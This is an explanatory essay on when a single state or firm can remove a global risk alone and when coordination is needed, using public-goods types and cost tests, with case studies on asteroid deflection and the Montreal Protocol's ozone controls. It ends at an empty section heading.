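# When one state or firm can deal with a global risk alone, and when coordination is needed

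## What it takes for one actor to deal with a shared risk

Some dangers threaten every country at once, such as a large asteroid on course for the Earth, a contagious disease or a warming climate. Reducing such a danger is a *global public good*, meaning a benefit that reaches every country whether or not it paid. Who has to act varies greatly between dangers. One space agency might deflect an asteroid, but no health ministry can eradicate a virus alone while it still circulates in other countries. The same reasoning applies to companies, including the few that train the most capable AI systems, so "actor" here means a state or a firm.

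The lighthouse is the classic example of a public good, as Kerry Whiteside (2009) notes in a review of *Why Cooperate?* by the economist Scott Barrett. It has the two properties by which economists recognise public goods. One ship's use of the light leaves no less for other ships, and the keeper cannot hide the light from a captain who refuses to pay. The second property encourages *free riding*, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving the cost to others. If enough captains choose to free ride, nobody builds the lighthouse.

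Free riding tends to be a bigger problem when more people share the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's example of neighbours who want to drain a meadow they own together. Two neighbours can agree to do it, because each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand will struggle, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Within a country, the government can solve this problem by taxing everyone. No such authority exists between countries, as Barrett points out in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). States therefore supply global public goods only voluntarily, and an agreement among them lasts only if its members prefer keeping it to breaking it.

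### Four ways to supply a public good

In the early 1980s Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. Economists had long assumed that the supply was the sum of what everyone put in. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Hal Varian, illustrates the differences with the walls of a city. Suppose three builders put in 1, 2 and 4 units of work. If they all strengthen the same stretch of wall, the city gets 7 units of protection. If each builds a different stretch, the city gets 1, because attackers climb over the lowest stretch. If each builds a complete wall, one inside the other, the city gets 4, because only the highest wall matters.

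One formula covers all three. Rank the contributions from the smallest, x₁, to the largest, xₙ, and give each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to an earlier paper, notes that a formula weighting each contribution gives the ordinary sum when every weight is one, and the weakest-link case when all the weight is on the smallest contribution. Putting all the weight on the largest contribution gives the best-shot case. Many real situations fall between these extremes.

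Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, applied these ideas to relations between states and added a category for things that states ought to refrain from doing. (He has a fifth, for common technical standards, which matters little for the removal of dangers.)

A **best-shot good** depends only on the single best effort, so one success is enough for everyone. When a group of hikers gets lost, one person who can read the map gets everyone home. Barrett calls this type "single best effort", and his main example is asteroid defence.

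In a **weakest-link good**, the actor that does least sets the level of protection for everyone. If one resident of a block of flats leaves the street door unlocked, all the residents are exposed. Disease eradication has the same form. Ordinary free riding makes little sense, because an actor that does less also lowers its own protection. Varian shows that identical actors, each acting in its own interest, can reach the level of effort that is best for the group. They can also get stuck at a lower level, even zero, because no one gains by locking a door that the neighbours leave open. When actors differ, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level, and a larger group is more likely to include one whose ratio is very low.

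The usual remedy is for richer members to pay for the weak ones, but this brings back free riding. Anomaly (2009), in another review of *Why Cooperate?*, observes that rich countries have a reason to help poor ones become reliable partners, but also a reason to let other rich countries pay for the help. Anomaly faults Barrett for ignoring this. I think the criticism is fair for any account that stops at "help the weakest", because the cost of the help is itself shared.

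The level of an **aggregate-effort good** depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. When housemates split one electricity bill, for example, each lamp that somebody turns off saves a little for all of them. Greenhouse gas emissions are the standard global case. Barrett noted in *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* (Resources, 2007) that neither the United States nor China was responsible for more than a quarter of the problem. In Varian's simplest model of summed effort, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else rides free. One rich merchant can do this for a wall by hiring all the masons, but no country can do it for emissions when most of them come from other countries.

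In **mutual restraint**, all the relevant actors supply the good by refraining from something, as passengers do in a quiet train carriage. Barrett's examples include the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on testing them. This type overlaps with the others because it describes what the actors do rather than how their efforts combine. A single breach can ruin the good, as a loud phone call does in the quiet carriage, or each breach can add a little to the damage.

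The types also call for different kinds of agreement. The table condenses part of a larger table in Barrett's book. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reprinted the larger table.

| Type | Must countries share costs? | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|
| Best shot | Yes, if they supply the good together | Not normally |
| Weakest link | In some cases | Yes, unless countries only need to coordinate |
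| Aggregate effort | Yes, with industrialised countries helping developing ones | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | No | Yes |

Restraint, in the last row, requires no budget, but it is hard to enforce because each actor that holds back gives up whatever it could have gained by going ahead.

A single danger can contain several of these problems, as AI Impacts argues about AI far more capable than people. Working out how to make such a system safe is a best-shot problem, since one solution could serve everyone. Preventing governments from seizing the benefits for themselves requires mutual restraint. A country could therefore solve the safety problem alone and still depend on its rivals' restraint.

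### The cost test

Suppose that one actor is able to remove a risk for everybody. Whether it will do so depends on a comparison of two quantities. Let bᵢ be what actor i gains if the risk disappears, and let c be the cost of removing it. For the world as a whole, the action is worth taking when the gains of all the actors together exceed the cost:

Σ bᵢ > c

One actor will pay for the action alone when the largest single gain exceeds the cost:

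max bᵢ > c

If an action costs more than any one actor would gain from it but less than all the actors would gain together, it is worth taking, but no actor will take it without help. The actors have to share the cost only in this case.

Mancur Olson, whose *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) first set out the free-rider problem in general form, called a group that meets the second condition a *privileged group*. At least one member of such a group gains enough from the shared good to pay for it alone. A shipping line that owns most of the vessels on a dangerous coast may build a lighthouse to protect its own ships, and fishing boats can then use the light for free. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) later described this result as a paradoxical "exploitation of the great by the small".

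A one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion is an expected loss of $100 billion. If the largest country would bear a quarter of the loss, its own expected loss is $25 billion.

- **Up to $25 billion**, the largest country pays alone. If the job costs $10 billion, it comes out $15 billion ahead even when nobody else contributes a cent, and the other countries receive $75 billion of protection for free.
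- **Between $25 billion and $100 billion**, it needs partners. The world still gains from the action, but the largest country would lose by paying the whole bill.
- **Above $100 billion**, it should not act, with or without partners. The remedy costs the world more than the danger does.

The middle range is where negotiations fail. Suppose that country A has the $25 billion stake, B has $20 billion, C has $15 billion, and many small countries share the remaining $40 billion. The job costs $38 billion, which is less than the combined stakes of A and B, or of A and C. If A and B split the bill in proportion to their stakes, B pays about $17 billion and ends up $3 billion better off. If C takes B's place, B gains the full $20 billion for free. C would likewise gain more by leaving the bill to A and B, so B and C both have good reason to delay, and a project with a net value of $62 billion to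 the world may never begin.

Inequality between countries makes it more likely that one of them will deal with a shared risk alone. If the same $100 billion loss were divided evenly among 190 countries, each would have only about half a billion dollars at stake. The $10 billion job that one large country would have done alone would then need a coalition of at least twenty. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods lists differences between countries among the factors that make global public goods easier to supply. *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (Econ Focus, Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, 2015) notes that rich nations have the most to lose economically from an asteroid strike and can best afford to prevent one.

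A privileged group may still get too little protection. The test above treats protection as all or nothing, but many protective measures come in degrees. In Olson's analysis, the member that values the good most keeps buying until another unit would not be worth the price to it, and the others, who already enjoy what it has bought, add nothing. If every $7 billion of spending halves whatever remains of the earlier $100 billion risk, the largest country, counting only its own quarter of the benefit, stops after about $9 billion, with about 40 percent of the risk still in place. A planner who counted everyone's benefit would spend about $23 billion and leave 10 percent. So even where one country will act alone, the others may want to pay it to do more.

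The test needs some adjustment for the other types of good. With a weakest-link good, every actor compares its own cost with its own gain, and a single actor whose cost exceeds its gain can hold up the rest until somebody compensates it. With an aggregate-effort good, one actor's money may buy only part of the result. With mutual restraint, the cost to each actor is the advantage it gives up.

### What the test leaves out

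Often, several actors could each deal with the risk alone. If two countries each have a stake larger than the cost, each would act if it had to but would rather wait for the other. Anomaly criticizes the optimistic view of best-shot goods on these grounds, arguing that leaders prefer to push the cost onto other countries that could also afford it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found this pattern in experiments, with the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods. People still contributed more than simple theory predicts, so they tend to wait for others but don't always do so.

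The other omission is harm. The test counts what the actors gain from removing the risk and what the work costs, and it assumes that the work hurts nobody. Let h be the harm that the action does to others. It is then worth taking for the world only when

Σ bᵢ − h > c

The actor's own calculation leaves out h, the damage its method does elsewhere. Suppose the largest country in the example can remove the risk for $10 billion by a method that does $120 billion of damage elsewhere. The country spends $10 billion to save $25 billion, so it is $15 billion better off. The world as a whole saves $100 billion but bears the $120 billion of damage and the $10 billion cost, so it is $30 billion worse off.

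A low price helps when the action is harmless but is a problem when it is not. If the action is cheap enough, the actor that wants the most of it can set the outcome for everyone. Such an actor is called a *free driver*. When many actors can each take the action but disagree about whether it will do harm, the most optimistic one decides whether it happens. This problem is known as the *unilateralist's curse*.

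People may also disagree about whether the result is a benefit. Barrett counts international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. Anomaly objects that many people have no informed opinion on these techniques, and that the idea of a public good works best for outcomes that everyone can readily see as beneficial. If a ban makes some people worse off, their bᵢ is negative and lowers the sum.

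### Four questions for every case

1. **How many actors must take part?** One may be enough for a best-shot good, while a weakest-link good requires all of them. An actor that cannot finish the job alone may still be able to pay others to do their share.
2. **How does the cost compare with the largest single stake?** The stake that counts is that of the actor who would pay. A company can weigh only what it stands to lose itself, which may be a small part of what its country or the world would lose.
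3. **How many actors are able to act?** A sole capable actor has nobody to wait for. With several, an expensive job may go undone while each waits, and a cheap one may go ahead against the wishes of nearly all of them.
4. **Whom else does the action harm?** If the harm is large, the other countries need a say in whether the action happens at all, even when the actor asks them for no money.

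## Asteroid deflection: one capable state is enough

Deflecting an asteroid is the standard example of a best-shot good, because one successful attempt protects every country. But someone has to find the asteroid first, and detection depends on many observers.

### Detection

Detection is closer to an aggregate-effort good, because each telescope sees only part of the sky and each new sighting narrows the estimate of an asteroid's orbit. Still, the United States pays for most of the work. NASA funds the most important searches, including the Pan-STARRS and ATLAS telescopes in Hawaii and the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona (Byers and Boley, *Planetary Defence*, 2023). NASA-funded surveys have discovered more than nine-tenths of known near-Earth asteroids. By 2023 astronomers had found nearly all near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, but only about 30 percent of those between 140 metres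 and a kilometre. Even a 140-metre asteroid could devastate a region.

No country has much reason to keep a discovery to itself. The first sightings are rarely enough to determine an asteroid's orbit, so the discoverer needs others to observe it too. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which the United Nations endorsed in 2013, coordinates these observations. By 2023, more than 40 space agencies, observatories and skilled amateurs had joined, including the Chinese space agency and a Russian observatory. All members must share what they find.

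The network issued its first formal warning in January 2025, about 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that an ATLAS telescope in Chile had found a month earlier. On 27 January the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 passed 1 percent, and the network notified the UN's space office two days later, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The estimate peaked at 3.1 percent in February and then fell almost to zero. The chance of a collision with the Moon later rose to 4.3 percent, as Parolari (2026) recounts in *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032*. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 then ruled out an impact on either body for at least 100 years, Farnocchia (2026) reports in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous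 near-Earth object 2024 YR4*. Nobody had to launch a deflection mission, and most asteroids that look dangerous at first turn out not to be a threat once astronomers know their orbits better.

### Deflection

The Earth moves by its own width in about seven minutes, so an asteroid that arrives a little early or late will miss. A tiny change of speed is enough if it comes years ahead. Byers and Boley give a rule of thumb for the change that shifts an asteroid's path by one Earth radius:

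Δv ≈ 3.5 / T

Here Δv is the change in the asteroid's speed in centimetres per second, and T is the number of years between the push and the predicted impact. A push ten years before impact must change the speed by 3.5 millimetres per second, and a push one year before must change it by ten times as much.

NASA tested the simplest method, ramming, in September 2022 with its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), which cost about $325 million. A spacecraft of roughly half a tonne hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, at about 6 kilometres per second. Dimorphos circles a larger asteroid, so astronomers could measure the effect from the ground by timing its orbit. NASA had set a 73-second change in orbital period as the minimum for success. The actual change was about 32 minutes, or 4 percent (FOX 35 Orlando, *China planning asteroid re-direct mission for planetary defense test*),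 some 26 times the minimum.

Debris did much of the work. A spacecraft of mass m that hits at speed v changes the speed of an asteroid of mass M by

Δv = β m v / M

where β is 1 if the spacecraft supplies the whole push, and more than 1 if rock flying out of the crater adds to it. Byers and Boley assumed a β of 2 for Dimorphos and expected a change of about 1 millimetre per second. Measurements after the impact gave about 2.7, which puts β above 3. At that rate, one hit would need about 13 years to move an asteroid like Dimorphos by one Earth radius. 2024 YR4 has only about a twentieth of the volume, so a single DART could have moved it much faster, at some risk of breaking it apart.

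No other state has yet moved an asteroid. Europe's Hera spacecraft reached Dimorphos in autumn 2026 to inspect the result, and ESA's *Watch live* announced its first close-up images for 25 November. Japan's Hayabusa2 probe flew past the asteroid Torifune in July 2026. Analysts quoted in *Nasa knows how to deflect an asteroid* (Ryall, 2026) saw the flyby as a sign of Japan's growing role in this field.

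China plans its own ramming test, with a second spacecraft to observe the collision. Long Lehao, a veteran of the Chinese space industry, told a conference in 2026 that the mission would launch in December 2027, according to China in Space's *China's First Asteroid Deflection Test Mission to Begin in Late 2027*. He gave the target as the asteroid 2016 WP8. In July 2026, however, *China eyes first kinetic impact test for asteroid defense* (Sun, 2026) described the project as still a feasibility study, with a different possible target about 30 metres wide. Once several states can deflect an asteroid, each may be tempted to let another pay for it.

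### Would one state pay?

Suppose astronomers find a kilometre-wide asteroid that might hit the Earth in 20 years. It has about 250 times the volume of Dimorphos, so the same change of speed would take about 250 DARTs and cost roughly $80 billion. Suppose also that the impact would cost each country one year's output. The United States would lose about $30 trillion, so it would gain by paying the whole cost of deflection if the chance of an impact were above 1 in 375. China would lose about $19 trillion, so its threshold would be about 1 in 240. Counting deaths as well would make both thresholds much lower.

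The case is weaker when no threatening asteroid has been identified. Byers and Boley estimate that asteroids wider than a kilometre hit Earth about once every 500,000 years. At those odds, preventing a $30 trillion loss is worth only $60 million a year, and DART cost more than five times that. Counting lives raises the figure a lot, but politicians who think four or five years ahead still give such a rare event a low priority. As late as 2009, Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* used deflection as a textbook example of a public good that neither markets nor governments supplied.

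A small asteroid may also threaten countries other than the richest ones. In early 2025 the possible impact points of 2024 YR4 ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. If losing a large city would cost a country $300 billion, a mission at DART's price is worthwhile for that country once the chance of losing the city passes about 1 in 900. No city on the line faced a chance close to that, because the 3.1 percent chance of impact was spread over thousands of kilometres. Together, the countries along the line could have had enough at stake to pay for a mission that none of them would have bought alone.

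Byers and Boley expect the spacefaring states to step in anyway, because a ruined city would disrupt trade and drive people across borders, and because deflecting the asteroid would be good practice. They also doubt that the public in a capable country would let its leaders abandon millions of people. In 2020 a working group of lawyers concluded that the law leaves states free to decide whether to help. Byers and Boley disagree because so many legal systems contain a duty to rescue, though they accept that no state has to build a deflection system.

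### A push that falls short

A state that pays for an entire deflection mission can still endanger other countries. As the push changes the asteroid's arrival time, the predicted impact point moves across the Earth's surface until the asteroid is on course to miss. If the push is too weak, the asteroid hits somewhere else along that path, perhaps in a country that was not previously at risk. Wiener and Hamilton (2025) point out in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* that even a successful slow deflection can raise the risk for some populations before removing it for everyone, and that those people may well object.

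The state deflecting an asteroid can't always choose which way to push it, because orbits usually make it much easier to ram an asteroid from one side than from the other. Byers and Boley describe an asteroid that would miss the Earth if it moved a little over half an Earth radius in one direction. If the spacecraft can push it only in the opposite direction, the asteroid has to move more than one and a half Earth radii, which takes about three times the push and carries the impact point across more of the Earth.

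At a conference in 2019, planners worked through an imaginary case in which an asteroid of 140 to 220 metres was heading for the Denver area. In the exercise, the American, European, Russian, Chinese and Japanese space agencies launched six spacecraft to ram it. Three reached it, but one collision broke the asteroid up, and a 60-metre fragment hit New York. The participants had considered sending a nuclear device as a back-up but could not agree in time.

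Both cities in the exercise were American. If the fragment had fallen on Mexico City, the states behind the mission would have owed Mexico compensation. Wiener and Hamilton read the law as making a state that fails to divert an asteroid completely liable for the damage on Earth, even if it made no mistake. This rule makes the acting state count harm to others in its own costs, but it may also discourage a state from trying to rescue another country.

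### Nuclear explosives

Ramming may not be enough for a large asteroid or one that astronomers find late. A nuclear explosion close to the surface would vaporise a layer of rock, and the escaping vapour would push the asteroid the other way. In a 2007 report to Congress, NASA rated this method 10 to 100 times as effective as the non-nuclear alternatives it analysed.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits every nuclear explosion in space, even one meant to deflect an asteroid. The United States, Russia, Britain and India are parties to it, while China and France are not. The UN Security Council could authorise an explosion, but any of its five permanent members could veto the decision. A state that went ahead without authorisation could plead necessity, though it might still have to pay for the damage.

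The treaty would probably not stop a state that faced a catastrophe. At least one nuclear power has indicated that it would "launch first, litigate second", according to Arms Control Law's *Planetary Defense and International Law* (2018). Arms Control Association's *Planetary Defense* proposes adapting the existing law instead. Countries without rockets have the most to gain from settling the rules early, because they would then have a say in what counts as an emergency.

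### The deflection dilemma

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised a more basic objection in *Nature* in 1994. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Large natural impacts are so rare that the ability to deflect asteroids might create a bigger danger than it removes. Wiener and Hamilton add that someone could also send an asteroid towards the Earth by accident, for example a mining company trying to steer it into a more convenient orbit.

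The usual reply is that steering an asteroid into a chosen target is much harder than making it miss Earth. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that nuclear explosions could knock an asteroid off course but are too crude to aim it at a particular country. The rule of thumb above supports this. With ten years to go, a defender must change the asteroid's velocity by 3.5 millimetres per second. An attacker must change it by about 21 centimetres per second if the asteroid would otherwise have passed at the distance of the Moon, about 60 Earth radii away. To land it within 50 kilometres of a chosen city, the attacker must get that change right to about one part in 7,500. Before DART, nobody could predict the push from a collision even to within a factor of two. The attacker would also have to wait years while astronomers everywhere watched the asteroid approach, and a state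 with nuclear missiles could use those to strike much sooner.

Gentler deflection methods weaken the reply. A *gravity tractor* is a spacecraft that flies beside an asteroid for years, using its own gravity to pull the asteroid off course. Its fine control would help a rescuer keep the asteroid away from other countries, but it would also help an attacker aim. Ord suggests that cruder methods may be better to develop for this reason, but they make a rescue more likely to go wrong. Banning the technology would be difficult because a ramming craft is little more than a heavy spacecraft, and a ban would leave the Earth less able to deal with natural impacts.

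### What the planning group coordinates

The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which the UN endorsed together with the warning network, had 18 space agencies as members by 2023. It works out which missions could reach an asteroid in time and recommends options to governments, but it cannot order or forbid a launch. NASA told the group about DART and did not ask other states for consent. Dimorphos posed no threat to the Earth, and the test could not have made it dangerous.

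A real threat would give the group more to do even if one state built and paid for the spacecraft. Governments would need to agree on the size of the risk and which way to push the asteroid. They would also have to keep a second mission from interfering with the first, since uncoordinated pushes could cancel out or break the asteroid apart. The group's legal experts have proposed drafting a template for these decisions in advance, because an emergency may leave little time to negotiate. Byers and Boley doubt that a voluntary body would hold together under that pressure, given how quickly governments sidelined the World Health Organization during the COVID-19 pandemic.

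## The ozone layer: a state that gained by acting alone still wanted a treaty

The ozone layer is the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. Every country that used CFCs added to the damage, so protecting the layer was an aggregate-effort good. The United States stood to gain from cutting its own CFCs even if no other country did, but it still pressed hard for a treaty.

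### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are so stable that almost nothing breaks them down near the ground. They drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then goes through a two-step cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then loses it to a free oxygen atom. This leaves the chlorine unchanged, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Over Antarctica, clouds that form in the extreme cold speed up the loss, and a "hole" opens in the ozone layer each southern spring.

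Many CFCs last in the atmosphere for decades or longer, so they build up even when emissions are steady. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) of its CFC rules, the world had to cut emissions of the two main CFCs by about 85 percent just to stop their concentrations from rising. The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s and a smaller share later, so it could not have achieved that cut alone, even by giving up CFCs completely.

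### From spray cans to Montreal

In 1974, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina published the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. American shoppers soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the EPA banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential products. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007), which compares the ozone and climate treaties, reports that American aerosol production fell by nearly 95 percent as a result. The ban cost little because other propellants and pump sprays could replace CFCs.

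Most European governments adopted only voluntary codes. Britain had a large export trade in CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's biggest producers. Europe overtook the United States as the main source of emissions. In 1983 the American government asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban, but the European Community refused. Bans in other countries would have protected Americans at almost no further cost to them.

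In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957. Negotiations then became more serious, and 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Its members agreed to freeze CFC use at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by 20 percent from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998. They would also freeze the use of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, from about 1992. The halving was a compromise between an American proposal for a 95 percent cut and a European one for a freeze.

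The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 14 March 1988. A day later, a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was declining around the world and linked the Antarctic hole to CFCs. On 24 March the American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the treaty's members also went beyond halving CFC production and agreed to end it by 2000.

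### The EPA's estimates

The EPA compared a world without controls to one in which only the United States applied the Montreal cuts and one in which most countries did. Barrett reproduced the results in *Environment and Statecraft*, and Sunstein took them from that book. The dollar figures cover only American costs and benefits, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States alone | Full protocol |
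|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |

For the United States, the benefits of acting alone would have been about 65 times the costs. But American cuts would mostly have delayed ozone loss. They would have prevented a third of the expected loss by 2050 but almost none by 2100, because growing use of ozone-depleting chemicals in other countries would have offset them. The delay would still have been valuable because it would have protected people from extra ultraviolet radiation in the meantime.

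Nearly all the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA expected that, without controls, about 3.7 million more Americans born before 2075 would die of skin cancer. It valued each life at $3 million and discounted future benefits by 2 percent a year. It also assumed that unrestricted CFC use would keep growing until 2050, which is a long extrapolation. Even at a 6 percent discount rate, the EPA found that the benefit from avoided cancer deaths was about 12 times the cost of the full protocol.

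Sunstein also cites far lower figures, based on a 1997 Canadian study, in which the protocol prevents about 333,500 skin cancer deaths worldwide by 2060. Much of the difference probably comes from the time span, since the EPA counted deaths well into the 22nd century. Even so, the cuts would have been worthwhile for the United States unless the EPA had overstated the benefit of acting alone by a factor of 65 or more.

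These figures cannot explain why the United States signed, because the EPA published them in August 1988, almost a year after the Montreal meeting. An earlier study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers could have had more influence, because it reached a similar conclusion in 1987, while Reagan administration officials were still arguing over what to propose. One senior participant called it a major break in the dispute. Sunstein concludes that the expected gain to Americans largely drove American policy. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, disputes the lesson Sunstein draws about cost-benefit analysis. The dates support some caution, because the Senate had already voted 80 to 2 for strong cuts, and the public had turned against spray cans a decade before anyone produced these estimates.

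### Why the United States wanted others to join

The simplest reason the United States still wanted a treaty is that cuts by other countries were worth a further $2.2 trillion to it and added nothing to its estimated costs, as the table shows. In the Canadian-based figures, the protocol cost the whole world about $235 billion. The two studies cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the United States could have paid the whole world's costs and still had a large net gain. However, it could not close factories in other countries without their consent.

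A second worry was *leakage*, which happens when one actor cuts back on an activity and others respond by doing more of it, cancelling part of the cut. If American factories make 100 tonnes less and foreign factories respond by making 30 tonnes more, leakage is 30 percent. CFCs were easy to make and ship, and demand for refrigerators was growing fast in poorer countries. Sunstein quotes a DuPont warning that production would move to countries outside the treaty unless participation was as broad as possible.

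Leakage also meant lost business for American producers, who had been through the aerosol ban while their European rivals kept selling. By 1986 the American firms expected further rules at home, partly because an environmental group had sued the EPA and won a deadline for a decision. If they were going to face limits anyway, they preferred that their competitors face them too.

Other countries might have cut CFCs without a treaty. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler pointed out in 1997 that many reduced emissions earlier and further than the protocol required, which suggests that each was following its own interest. Sunstein accepts much of this but adds that the negotiations may have prompted the early cuts by spreading information and warning firms of coming restrictions. As late as 1987, the European Community wanted only a freeze. The argument from self-interest is also much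 weaker for poor countries than for rich ones. Developing countries saw little reason to give up cheap refrigeration, and many had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer because the skin cancer it helps prevent mainly affects light-skinned people.

### Making it worthwhile to join

The treaty's designers used trade restrictions to give reluctant countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members a year after the protocol took effect, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them. The bans also covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.

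Suppose joining would cost a country $50 million a year, and its own cuts would bring it $10 million in health benefits. It would lose $40 million by joining, so it stays out. Now suppose it earns $100 million a year by exporting refrigerators. If members make up a fifth of its market, the ban on trade with non-members costs it $20 million, and staying out is still cheaper. If they make up two-thirds, the ban costs it about $67 million, and joining is cheaper. Once it joins, the countries still outside are shut out of a larger market.

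Such a scheme has a tipping point, which in this example comes when members account for 40 percent of the market. Countries have reason to wait until membership passes that point, and then to join quickly. The protocol therefore took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no early member was put at a disadvantage by belonging to a small group.

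Threats to block trade are often not credible, because carrying them out also hurts the country that made them. Barrett argued that this one was credible, because without trade restrictions members would have lost business to non-members, whose increased production would have offset the members' cuts. Members hardly had to carry out the threat, because nearly every country joined. South Korea, which made CFCs and exported goods containing them, stayed out at first but joined in 1992.

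Using only a threat against poor countries would have been hard to justify. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had used more than 90 percent of its CFCs. The protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years before their cuts began, but both still refused to join without funding. In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the additional cost of switching to other chemicals, for example by re-equipping a refrigerator factory. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

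Joining cost poor countries little because of the fund, and the trade bans made it expensive to stay out. The sums were tiny compared with the $2.2 trillion the EPA expected the United States alone to gain from action abroad.

### Did DuPont lead?

In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it opposed most regulation for the next decade. One of its executives told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". The company largely dropped its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it a few years later. Even so, DuPont's announcement is sometimes described as a company giving up a profitable product for the good of the planet.

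In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs, and it had commercial reasons to do so. The likely substitutes cost several times as much, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained on sale. A treaty would create a market for the substitutes, and DuPont was ahead of its European rivals in developing them. Some European officials suspected that American firms had secretly finished the work already. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business and, as Sunstein notes, not an especially profitable one.

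The timing in 1988 fits the scientific explanation better than the commercial one. On 4 March DuPont's chairman wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The NASA panel reported on 15 March, and nine days later the company reversed itself. Its commercial position had hardly changed in those three weeks.

DuPont could also have profited by being slow to introduce substitutes for CFCs. The EPA planned to give existing producers quotas for CFCs and shrink the supply, which would push up the price. It estimated that higher prices would transfer between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion from consumers by 2000, and warned that producers who received this money might delay substitutes. A company interested only in short-term profits might well have waited.

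Both explanations probably hold. DuPont seems to have acted when it did because of the panel's findings, while the treaty and the prospect of selling substitutes made the decision affordable. DuPont led the chemical industry, but it waited for measurements, whereas governments had already signed the treaty on the basis of a theory. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator at Montreal, told the Senate that the treaty had imposed substantial short-term costs to prevent dangers that were still speculative.

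DuPont could not have protected the ozone layer by itself either. It made roughly a quarter of the world's CFCs, and if it had withdrawn before the treaty, its competitors could have taken over its customers. Even its own exit took years. The company planned to stop American production at the end of 1994, but the EPA asked it to continue through 1995 so that drivers could still refill their car air conditioners.

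### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

By 2010 the protocol had banned almost all CFC production, and the concentration of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, was falling steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or about a quarter. Decaying foam in old refrigerators and buildings releases CFC-11, but not in a pattern that could explain the rise, so somebody was making it again.

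Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam manufacturers in China, and many admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from a South Korean island and a Japanese island, along with models of the wind, to work out where the gas had come from. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, and no station was well placed to find the rest.

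China inspected factories, seized illegal stocks and prosecuted producers. Two studies published in 2021 found that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level.

Trade bans against non-members did not help here, because the factories were inside a member country and were breaking its own law. The treaty relied on the Chinese government to enforce the rules and on outsiders being able to notice violations. CFC-11 has no significant natural source and spreads through the whole atmosphere, so distant instruments could detect the cheating, although several years passed before anyone reported it.

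### Recovery so far

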